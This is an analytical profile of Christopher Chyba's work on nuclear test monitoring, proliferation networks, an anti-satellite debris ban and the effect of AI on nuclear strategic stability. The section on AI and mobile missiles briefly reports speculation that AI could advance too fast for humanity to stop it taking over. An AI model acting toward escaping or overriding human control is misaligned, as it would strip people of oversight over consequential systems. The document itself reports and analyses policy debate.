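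They had in mind a magnitude 3.6 event that seismometers recorded in Western Australia in 1993, which later caused concern because of a possible link to the Aum Shinrikyo group. By the formula above, the signal matches an underground explosion of about 74 tons or an impact of 3.7 kilotons. An iron meteorite less than four metres across would have been enough, and bodies of that size hit land about once every 30 years. Eyewitness reports were consistent with a meteorite, but preliminary searches had not found the crater, about 125 metres wide, that it should have left. Seismologists could locate even a magnitude 4 event only to within about 10,000 square kilometres, so the missing crater is weak evidence against a meteorite, but without it a meteorite is only a plausible explanation.

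The monitoring network still picks up much besides explosions, according to Nautilus' *5 Things That Sound, Move, or Smell Like a Nuclear Explosion* (2014). WMD Junction (2013) describes how the network's infrasound sensors, which detect very low-frequency sound, helped establish that the large meteor over Russia in February 2013 was about 17 metres across. The 1998 paper had suggested infrasound as one way to check whether a suspicious event was an impact.

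The MacArthur Foundation gave Chyba a fellowship in 2001, when he was 41, citing his work on the test ban, organic matter from space, and bioterrorism.

### Stanford CISAC

By then he was co-director of Stanford CISAC. His CV dates the post from October 1999 to July 2005, though Stanford CISAC's announcement of his departure gives his tenure as five years. The centre traditionally has two directors, a social scientist and a scientist or engineer, so that its policy research draws on both kinds of expertise. Chyba's counterpart was the political scientist Scott Sagan. After Chyba left, Sagan ran the centre alone while it searched worldwide for another scientist. Chyba kept his chair at the SETI Institute throughout, and in 2001 he was still obliged to give it the larger share of his time.

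In 2002 he also joined the National Academy of Sciences' committee on international security and arms control. In 2005 the committee published a 250-page assessment of methods for monitoring nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them. Chyba's own main contribution to the nuclear debate in these years was an article he wrote with Chaim Braun, an energy consultant and science fellow at Stanford CISAC.

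### How developing countries could arm one another

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members not to acquire the weapons. The industrial countries that made the necessary equipment had long supported the treaty by agreeing not to sell to suspect buyers. In *Proliferation Rings*, Braun and Chyba (2004) argued that this approach was becoming less effective because developing countries had begun to supply one another.

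They described two networks. North Korea was at the centre of the first, which traded in missiles. It had bought several Soviet-made Scuds from Egypt in the late 1970s, worked out how to copy them, and then sold missiles to Pakistan, Iran, Libya, Syria and others. The second network was centred on Pakistan and traded in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, had worked at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands and took design information and a list of the plant's suppliers home in 1975.

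The networks connected because Pakistan and North Korea each had what the other needed. In 1990 the United States stopped most military aid to Pakistan, including F-16 aircraft that could have been adapted to carry nuclear bombs. It was also pressing China to limit missile sales. Pakistan turned to North Korea for the Nodong, a missile with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres, and tested its own version in April 1998. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with Washington and wanted another route to a bomb. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and in 1998 Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge designs and components. By 2001 North Korea was apparently trying to buy parts for about 4,000 centrifuges.

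Khan's most ambitious customer was Libya, which was buying a nearly complete enrichment plant. A Malaysian firm made components, and the network shipped them through Dubai to hide their destination. A Turkish firm supplied motors, and European engineers whom Khan knew from his earlier career provided expertise. The network also sold Libya the design of a workable nuclear weapon. It earned an estimated $100 million from Libya, compared with $3 million for two containers of surplus centrifuge equipment that went to Iran in 1994 and 1995.

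Such trade saves time as well as money. Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972 and seems to have produced highly enriched uranium only in 1985–86. The CIA estimated that North Korea started developing centrifuges in 2000 and would reach full production by the middle of the decade, in about half the usual time. This comparison is one of the weaker parts of the article, because North Korea denied having a uranium programme and Braun and Chyba acknowledged that its history was poorly understood. Much of their evidence for the trades came from press reports that quoted unnamed officials.

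Their argument about export controls was stronger. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of exporting countries. North Korea's missile sales broke no agreement, because neither it nor its customers had joined the group that restricts missile exports. Many centrifuge parts also have civilian uses, and once a country can make the parts itself, there are no shipments to intercept.

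Even so, their cases show that the networks still relied on the old suppliers. Khan's centrifuges were based on European designs, and North Korea tried to buy its aluminium tubes from a German company. Controls worked in some cases. Authorities stopped a shipment of those tubes in Egypt, and in October 2003 German and Italian officials seized Libya's centrifuge parts from a ship, the *BBC China*. Braun and Chyba left open whether Khan's network was a last hard case or an early example of a problem that would become common. They advised governments to plan for the second possibility, since there might already be other copies of a weapon design Libya had received.

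### Remedies for supply and demand

Some of their proposals would tighten existing controls. They wanted better protection for weapons material in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, and wanted exporting countries to tell one another when they refused a licence. They also wanted more states to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets international inspectors look for undeclared nuclear sites instead of only checking declared ones. Only 58 states had ratified it by June 2004.

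In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of weapons technology but does not specify which countries should be refused. Braun and Chyba suggested allowing a country to import nuclear equipment only if it had the Additional Protocol in force and was complying with it. Suppliers could still apply stricter rules.

But Braun and Chyba thought that controls on technology might well fail in the long run, and that one of their purposes was to gain time to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. They also saw a problem of fairness in the new rules, which placed more burdens on countries that had given up the bomb, some of which had neighbours they suspected of building one. To compensate these countries, they proposed an Energy Security Initiative. Countries in good standing could lease reactor fuel at a subsidised price and return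 it after use, and some might get help with electricity grids or other kinds of energy.

This offer suits some of their cases better than others. They described security as an especially important motive for seeking nuclear weapons, and cheap fuel would not have protected Pakistan from India. They therefore also recommended security guarantees and a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, which would cap the arsenals of India, Israel and Pakistan. They criticised the Bush administration for policy statements that North Korea and Iran could read as threats of nuclear attack.

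The Wilson Quarterly summarised the article for a general audience in *Coping with the Nuclear Genie*, and MIT Press reprinted it in a 2010 collection. Chyba also developed the subject in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy: Confronting Today's Threats* (2006), a 340-page book he edited with the arms-control lawyer George Bunn. Chyba, Braun and Bunn wrote two of its chapters, one on the new challenges to nonproliferation and one on strategies for dealing with them. Bunn and Chyba wrote the final chapter, on American nuclear weapons policy.

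### Director at Princeton

In 2005 Chyba moved to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). Frank von Hippel, a theoretical physicist, and Harold Feiveson, who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, had founded it in 1974. Sources differ on Chyba's title. Stanford CISAC announced that he was leaving to become co-director. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA’s Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years*, the founders ran the program together until 2006, and Chyba then directed it until 2016, when Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser became co-directors. Eric Hand, in *Worriers and Optimists*, a profile of the group for Princeton's alumni magazine, also writes that Chyba arrived in 2005 and became director in 2006.

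Chyba's colleagues did most of the work for which SGS is known. Von Hippel spent three decades trying to keep plutonium out of civilian nuclear power, and he co-chaired the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which estimates each country's stocks of weapons-usable material. Glaser designed a way for research reactors to run on uranium unsuitable for bombs, with almost no loss of performance. Mian and others brought together physicists from India and Pakistan. An MIT expert told Eric Hand that the Princeton group had had "enormous influence" on policymakers, referring to this research on nuclear materials.

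Chyba was particularly interested in biology, and under him the group also studied biological weapons and ways to improve disease surveillance. He continued to publish on his own subjects. In 2007, he and J. D. Koenig published a study in *Science and Global Security* of whether existing rockets could deflect a dangerous asteroid.

### Do American weapons affect other countries' decisions?

In *Time for a Systematic Analysis*, published in Arms Control Today in December 2008, Chyba examined whether American nuclear weapons policy affects proliferation, a question on which American officials kept contradicting one another. George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn, all prominent figures in US security policy, had argued that the world would not cooperate against proliferation unless Washington committed itself to eventual disarmament. Harold Brown and John Deutch, who had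 both held senior posts at the Pentagon, replied that a country seeks the bomb for its own security and that no change in the American arsenal would directly influence its decision. Others warned that cuts could make proliferation worse, because some allies had forgone nuclear weapons only because American ones protected them.

Chyba thought that each side was generalising from different countries, and he divided states into four groups:

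- **Existing nuclear powers.** American policy may influence the size of their arsenals, their doctrines and their willingness to act against proliferators.
- **Determined proliferators, such as North Korea and Iran.** The direct effect appears to be small. Both pressed ahead while the United States was making large cuts. American conventional forces may matter more, and after the 1991 Gulf War India's army chief reportedly drew the lesson "don't fight the Americans without nuclear weapons".
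- **Allies that rely on American protection, such as Japan.** If they lost confidence in that protection, one of them might build its own weapons.
- **All other states without nuclear weapons.** Few of them want a bomb, but inspections and sanctions depend on their support. Many of their diplomats said that this support would be easier to give if the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

He concluded that the United States should still pursue reductions and ratify the test-ban treaty, while reassuring allies and not expecting North Korea to follow its example. The case for reductions thus depends mainly on the last group, for which the evidence is mostly what diplomats say. Chyba warned that foreign ministries might have their own reasons for blaming the nuclear powers, and that there had been too little empirical research. Later studies count against his view. Miller (2024), in *The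 Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, reports that statistical work and case studies both find that American disarmament policy was not a major factor in whether key countries made nonproliferation commitments.

Seven months later Chyba published a guide to the wider policy debate with J. D. Crouch, who had been deputy national security adviser to President George W. Bush. One dispute they describe is about dissuasion, the idea that American military strength can discourage other countries from trying to compete (Chyba and Crouch, 2009). Both sides accept that a rival could respond in some way other than matching the American arsenal. Sceptics add that such a response might be harder to deal with than more warheads. American strategists also disagree about whether it would be acceptable for China to have about as many weapons as the United States, which could happen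 if the nuclear powers all reduced to small arsenals.

### A ban on making debris

His other main proposal from the Princeton years concerned weapons in space. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of 864 kilometres. The collision produced more than 2,300 pieces large enough to track and perhaps 150,000 larger than a centimetre, which is big enough to wreck a satellite. Some will stay in orbit for centuries. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failed satellites at 247 kilometres, where the thin upper atmosphere soon drags debris down.

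In *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons*, Liemer and Chyba (2010) based their proposal on this difference in height. Ross Liemer had written his Princeton senior thesis on China's anti-satellite weapons. He and Chyba thought a ban on the weapons themselves was unworkable, because any satellite that can manoeuvre can ram another, and a missile-defence interceptor might need only new software to attack satellites. They proposed instead to ban countries from deliberately destroying or damaging any object in space above a certain altitude if doing so created debris. The United States already tracked more than 14,000 objects in orbit, so it would be able to detect a violation.

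Liemer and Chyba put the ceiling at 250 to 300 kilometres, so American missile-defence tests, which took place at about 230 kilometres, could continue. The International Space Station orbits at around 350. Debris too small to track falls to Earth in about a month from 300 kilometres but takes about a year from 400. They suggested a ban in geostationary orbit alone if states would not accept this limit, because debris at that altitude, some 36,000 kilometres, stays in orbit effectively for ever.

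The obvious weakness is that countries could keep developing the weapons by testing them at lower altitudes. Liemer and Chyba conceded that a country able to hit a satellite below 300 kilometres would probably feel confident of hitting slower ones higher up. They accepted this because a complete ban would preserve the advantage of China, Russia and the United States, which had already tested, and newer space powers might refuse to join. A violator might also claim that a collision was an accident, but they pointed out that navigation errors are much more likely to cause a miss than a hit.

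One of their notes describes a more technical difficulty. A limit on the altitude of a test does not fully control where the fragments go. The 2008 American intercept took place at 247 kilometres, but two days later half of the tracked debris was on orbits that reached 600 kilometres or higher. They suggested adding a request that countries try to keep debris from rising far above the limit.

Their model was the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It succeeded partly because it could be verified and partly because the public feared radioactive fallout. They doubted that space debris would cause similar concern without a serious accident.

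According to *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban* (2024), the United States announced in April 2022 that it would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired directly from the Earth, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on such tests that December. Neither is a binding treaty. The American pledge covers only one type of weapon but applies at every altitude, whereas Liemer and Chyba wanted a ban that covered any method that made debris but exempted low altitudes. Specialists were already discussing limited bans in 2007, and there is no good reason to credit the 2010 article with the pledge.

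The altitude limit still has supporters. An article in The Space Review recommends a treaty between the United States and China restricting these missile tests above a ceiling in the same range, 250 to 300 kilometres. In *Verifying Compliance*, Silverstein (2023) draws on earlier arms-control and environmental agreements, as Liemer and Chyba did, to work out how governments could check each other's compliance with such limits.

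## How does he judge the effect of AI and other new technologies on the risk of nuclear war?

Chyba's main statement on AI and nuclear war is an essay from spring 2020, and he appears to have published little on the subject since. The essay came out of a project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society that also sponsors policy research. Chyba became co-chair of the project in 2017, alongside Robert Legvold, a political scientist at Columbia University. The project aimed to develop a new framework for relations among the nine countries with nuclear weapons, according to the Academy's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*. Contributors met experts in four American cities and consulted officials at the State and Defense Departments. Scott Sagan, Chyba's former co-director at Stanford CISAC, and Vipin Narang later led a second phase on countries with small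 nuclear forces.

Chyba and Legvold edited the Spring 2020 issue of *Dædalus*, the Academy's journal. In their conclusion, *Strategic Stability & Nuclear War*, Chyba and Legvold (2020) describe three worries behind the issue: relations among the nuclear powers were becoming more complicated, arms control between the United States and Russia had nearly collapsed, and new technologies seemed likely to make matters worse. These trends could also reinforce one another. Steven Miller, a contributor, pointed out that China and Russia see American defences against a few North Korean missiles as the groundwork for a larger system against their own. China's response may then affect what India does.

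### What makes a technology destabilising

In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) divides strategic stability into two parts. Crisis stability means states do not escalate to nuclear use, even in a crisis or a conventional war. It requires that each side expect devastating retaliation if it strikes first, and that neither be likely to stumble into nuclear war through false information or a breakdown in command. Arms race stability means states have reason to avoid cycles of competitive deployment, which are expensive and can produce weapons that make a first strike more attractive.

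*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines a situation as stable when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Chyba's definition of stability also covers mistakes, which account for much of his concern about AI.

He used multiple-warhead missiles to show that a technology's effect depends on where a country deploys it. Russia's SS-19, a land-based intercontinental missile, carries six warheads that can each hit a different target. An attacker could therefore destroy six warheads by using two against the missile's silo, which gives both sides a reason to fire first. Missiles on a submarine are not vulnerable in this way, because the attacker cannot find the submarine. But Chyba added that extra warheads at sea may still make a rival more afraid of an overwhelming first strike. In 1993 the United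 States and Russia signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from their land-based missiles, but it never entered into force.

His framework consists of eleven questions in three groups, which he calls axes:

- Pace and spread: Is the technology a weapon, or an enabling technology with broad military and intelligence uses? Will it spread quickly among the major powers? Can a country make important advances that its rivals do not see? Is the technology developing faster than governments can negotiate rules for it?
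- Deterrence and defence: Could an attack be destructive enough to provoke a nuclear response? Could the victim identify the attacker? Might a rival mistake some other use of the technology for preparation for a first strike? Are there credible defences, and would they add to stability or reduce it?
- Decisions in a crisis: Does the technology make a first strike much more effective? Does it change how much time leaders have, or how well they understand what is happening? Would its deployment create the conditions for a "normal accident"?

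The last term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. It refers to failures in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too fast for people to intervene. The usual safety measures do not easily prevent such failures and can make them worse.

Several answers depend on the adversary. American missile defence might deter North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, but China might fear that the same system could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. The framework also covers disease, a long-standing interest of Chyba's. He considered better disease surveillance purely stabilising, and noted that the Obama administration had cited biological weapons as a reason not to limit its nuclear arsenal to deterring nuclear attack. A country that released a pathogen hoping to stay anonymous might therefore provoke a nuclear response if the victim identified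 the country responsible.

The questions have no weights, so two analysts could answer all eleven the same way and still disagree about whether to deploy a technology. Chyba offered the framework to get governments to consider the dangers systematically, and expected others to modify it.

### Hypersonic weapons and satellites

Chyba first applied the questions to hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket lifts such a vehicle into the upper atmosphere, and it then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, manoeuvring on the way. Chyba was not convinced by the common worry that these vehicles leave the other side too little time to react. Ordinary missile warheads already re-enter the atmosphere at up to 24 times the speed of sound, and one fired from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrives in about 14 minutes. He wanted analysts to work out exactly when a glide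 vehicle would give less warning than that.

He took the vehicle's manoeuvrability more seriously. Dean Wilkening, a defence analyst at Johns Hopkins, had argued that a country under attack might not know the target until the last few minutes. If the United States fired one at conventional forces in China, Chinese leaders might think it was aiming at their nuclear weapons and launch them while they still could. But Chyba thought there was still time for arms control, because countries have to test these vehicles and rivals can follow the tests.

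The Pentagon had considered quickly launching replacements for satellites destroyed by anti-satellite weapons. Chyba saw this as a sensible military measure that would do little for stability. A missile attack on the United States takes about 30 minutes, so if an early-warning satellite has just stopped working, a replacement in a few hours will not reassure a president who fears that missiles are already on their way. Chyba preferred to make the existing system harder to disable, for example by spreading its functions among many satellites.

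### AI and the search for mobile missiles

AI was his third example, and in most respects the one least suited to arms control. It is an enabling technology, and in the United States industry drives much of its development. Chyba could not imagine a plausible system of inspection for something so widespread. Missile defence requires tests that rivals can see, but a government can develop military AI in secret, and rivals may not learn of an advance until someone uses it, and perhaps not even then. This secrecy makes them more likely to assume the worst. Chyba mentioned that some observers were asking whether AI would advance too fast for humanity to prevent it from taking over. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Henry Kissinger, but did not say whether he agreed.

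His detailed example is about finding missiles. A country that fears a first strike can put its missiles in hardened silos or keep them moving. American warheads have become so accurate that hardening offers little protection. Chyba and Legvold cite estimates that a submarine-launched warhead of 455 kilotons can land within a football field's length of its target after flying more than 6,000 miles. Russia and China therefore have some ICBMs on launchers that travel by road. These launchers are not hardened, so they are safe only while the enemy does not know where they are.

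A large enough fleet of satellites could watch all the roads almost continuously. People could not examine so many images in time, but an AI system might pick out the launchers in near real time. If it did so reliably, the United States could target the mobile missiles as well as the silos, and Russia and China might lose confidence that they could retaliate.

No such system existed in 2020, but Chyba thought companies' satellite projects made one conceivable within twenty years. Planet Labs had more than 300 small satellites, which imaged the Earth's entire landmass every day at a resolution of three to five metres. Capella Space planned hourly radar images that would work in any weather. SpaceX hoped to launch 12,000 communications satellites, at a time when about 2,100 active satellites of all kinds were in orbit. A country could still hide its launchers in tunnels, flood the roads with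 decoys, or jam and hack the satellites.

The system could be dangerous even if it worked poorly, because Russia and China could not safely assume that it would fail. Even if the satellites had some other purpose, a change in American doctrine could quickly turn them to this one. Some of the likely responses would create new risks. Decoys would make a first strike harder, but would also make it harder to count missiles for a treaty. An attempt to blind the satellites might look like the start of a nuclear attack. A government might also decide to launch on warning, firing when sensors indicate incoming missiles but before any have landed, so that a false alarm could start a war.

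In this scenario AI never controls a weapon. It increases the danger by changing what each side believes about its own vulnerability.

### Who makes the decision?

Chyba also discussed a proposal to give AI much more direct control. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence scholars with the US Air Force, argued that new Russian weapons might leave American leaders too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" to detect an attack and direct American nuclear forces. They called this a "dead hand", after a retaliatory system that the Soviet Union reportedly built.

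Chyba accepted that the aim was to preserve deterrence. But he thought an AI system of this kind, facing fast new Russian weapons, would probably meet both conditions for a normal accident. One complicated system would be reacting to another too fast for people to correct an error, and such an error could end human civilisation.

Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy. If AI selects and interprets the data, leaders may feel they have no choice but to trust it, which psychologists call automation bias. Chyba expected this pressure to grow as decisions moved towards "machine speed", since a country that stopped to think might be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

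In their conclusion to the issue, Chyba and Legvold accepted that AI would interpret more and more military data, but recommended that governments never let it "enter or creep into" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They listed this among the recommendations made by only one or a few contributors, not as a consensus of the volume. The word "creep" matters because a government can refuse to build a dead hand but will find it much harder to tell when a machine's advice has become the decision.

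The political scientist Kroenig is more optimistic, arguing that new technologies in American and allied forces will probably reinforce strategic stability. He agrees with Chyba that deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But Chyba's satellite example suggests that strengthening one country's forces can weaken another's confidence that it could retaliate, so the assessment depends heavily on whether one considers only the American side.

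Lin (2025) sees benefits in more routine uses of AI, such as planning, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure. Chyba's essay hardly considers these uses, which are far removed from a decision to launch. The two are close on the most dangerous questions. Like Chyba, Lin wants meaningful human control and warns that international limits on AI would be difficult to verify.

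### Talking where inspection is impossible

Chyba still saw some role for arms control. He thought treaties could limit some classes of hypersonic vehicle and cap the number of satellites, which are easy to count and track. A cap would also reduce space debris, which he had sought to limit in 2010 by proposing a ban on anti-satellite tests. The United States would have to give up some hope of destroying an enemy's missiles before launch in exchange for greater stability. Chyba admitted that the political arguments against this were obvious.

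For AI and other technologies that inspectors cannot monitor, he recommended that rivals discuss how a conflict might turn nuclear and what could prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union had built some shared understanding over fifty years of negotiation and dialogue. Legvold and Chyba (2020) wrote in *The Search for Strategic Stability in a New Nuclear Era* that no other pair or trio of nuclear powers had anything comparable. They wanted the United States, Russia and China to discuss, among other things, which actions each would find especially threatening.

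Talks of this kind cannot reveal a rival's secret advances, which were one of Chyba's main reasons for worrying about AI. The talks could still help with the satellite problem, where much of the danger comes from misreading the other side's actions.

### What has changed since 2020

The essay dates from 2020, before today's large language models, and the AI in its examples mostly sorts surveillance data or triggers retaliation. The diplomatic setting has also changed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to expire in 2021. Chyba and Legvold urged the two governments to extend it to 2026, though most of their contributors doubted they would. The governments did, but the contributors were right to doubt that a successor would follow.

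New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that negotiations on a replacement had still not begun by late September.

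Governments have made more progress on human control. RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a provision of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 that also calls for keeping a human in the loop. It adds that full automation faces a technical obstacle, because nobody has data from real nuclear wars on which to train a system.

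The 2024 statement matches the recommendation that Chyba and Legvold made four years earlier, but many specialists held the same view, and nothing shows that Chyba and Legvold's work influenced the statement. It rules out a dead hand but does not address automation bias or the search for mobile missiles, both of which can occur even when a human makes the final decision. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the two countries go further and discuss how AI might contribute to escalation and how to handle its errors. Chyba wanted a similar kind of exchange.

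Three-way talks also look a little less remote. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

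### A seat for the science adviser

Chyba next commented publicly on AI, briefly, in an article about White House decision-making that he wrote with Ethan Magistro, then a philosophy undergraduate at Princeton. In *The President’s Science Advisor Should Be a Full Member*, Chyba and Magistro (2020) list AI among many security issues that officials cannot judge without technical knowledge. They mention its use in warfare, intelligence, surveillance and autonomous machines, and its short-term and long-term risks. They also warn that several new technologies might interact and cause an accidental escalation to nuclear war.

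The National Security Council itself has only about ten members, including the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. Each president can add others. Most of its preparatory work goes through the Principals Committee, a cabinet-level group that settles what lower-level officials cannot. Under Obama, the science adviser attended the committee when its agenda included scientific issues. Trump's first-term directives gave the adviser no role. Chyba and Magistro wanted Joe Biden, then president-elect, to make the adviser a full member of both bodies.

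They thought an invitation was not enough because officials without scientific training may not notice that a question has a technical side. Officials may also prefer to leave out someone who could slow a decision or oppose them. A full member would see every agenda and could skip meetings with no scientific content.

One objection is that the other members already have scientists on their staffs. Chyba and Magistro replied that a department uses its experts to support its own position. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency once provided more independent advice on weapons, but the government abolished the agency in a deal between Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden in 1997. Another objection is that Congress might demand testimony about the council's private discussions, because the science adviser usually also heads OSTP, a post that requires Senate confirmation. But the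 budget director also needs Senate confirmation and sat on the Principals Committee under both Obama and Trump.

The article appeared on 11 December 2020, around the time Chyba was working for Biden's transition team. He returned to OSTP at the start of 2023 and spent two years there as a special government employee, a category for temporary advisers. He was still there at the time of the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024, but his Princeton biography does not describe his work at OSTP, and no public record connects him with the statement.
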